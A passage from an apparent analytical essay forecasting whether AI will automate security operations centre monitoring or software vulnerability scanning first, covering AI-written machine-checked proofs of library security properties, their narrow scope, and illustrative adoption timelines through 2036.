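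Stamos told Otto that much of today's software may never be secure against AI because programmers wrote it in languages that allow memory errors and never proved that it was correct. In that case, he says, companies would have to rebuild the software everyone relies on, "and nobody is doing that".

Since he said this, AI has made part of the job much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing flaws. Experts had earlier spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system.

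A machine-checked proof starts with a precise statement, such as "this function never reads outside its own memory". The AI writes an argument that the statement follows from the code, and a small, separate program checks every step. The checker rejects faulty arguments, so the AI doesn't have to be trustworthy. Proof is therefore an extreme case of work whose results are easy to verify.

Unlike fuzzing, a proof can show that a whole class of flaws is absent. If proofs become common, the code they cover could stop needing scans for memory errors. Forecasters would then have to decide whether a task nobody needs any more counts as automated.

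The proofs are narrow, though. One set covers single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, on inputs up to a fixed size. Like any proof, they cover only the properties someone specified. They also don't protect against stolen passwords or phishing, which account for much of what a SOC must detect. Proofs could therefore remove the need for a large part of scanning by 2036 but leave most monitoring in place.

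### Three readings of the forecasts

The argument that monitoring will be automated first rests mainly on adoption. Practitioners expect AI to help there soonest, and analysts predict that most large SOCs will at least try it by 2028. Staff at an ordinary company, which may write little software of its own, also spend far more time on triage than on searching for flaws, so the company could let AI sort its alerts years before it uses AI to examine code. This is strong evidence that monitoring jobs will change first, but weaker evidence that AI will first work without approval in monitoring, because the forecasts are mostly about pilots and partial use.

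The argument for scanning being automated first is that AI already finds memory errors that experts missed and can search for days without anyone approving its steps. Musser and Garriott, writing in 2021, also expected scanning to come first. However, the argument holds only if the search counts as the whole job, and a defender isn't safer until somebody fixes what the search found.

There may be no single order, because the steps of the two jobs will probably interleave. In the illustrative ranges, half of software makers could run unattended searches by 2031, and half of SOCs could let software lock suspicious accounts by 2034. Software could take over closing most alerts, writing difficult patches and installing updates on company networks at about the same time or in any order. A hospital might let software close alerts in 2031 and still have an engineer approve every update to its patient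 record system in 2036, while a browser maker might do the opposite.
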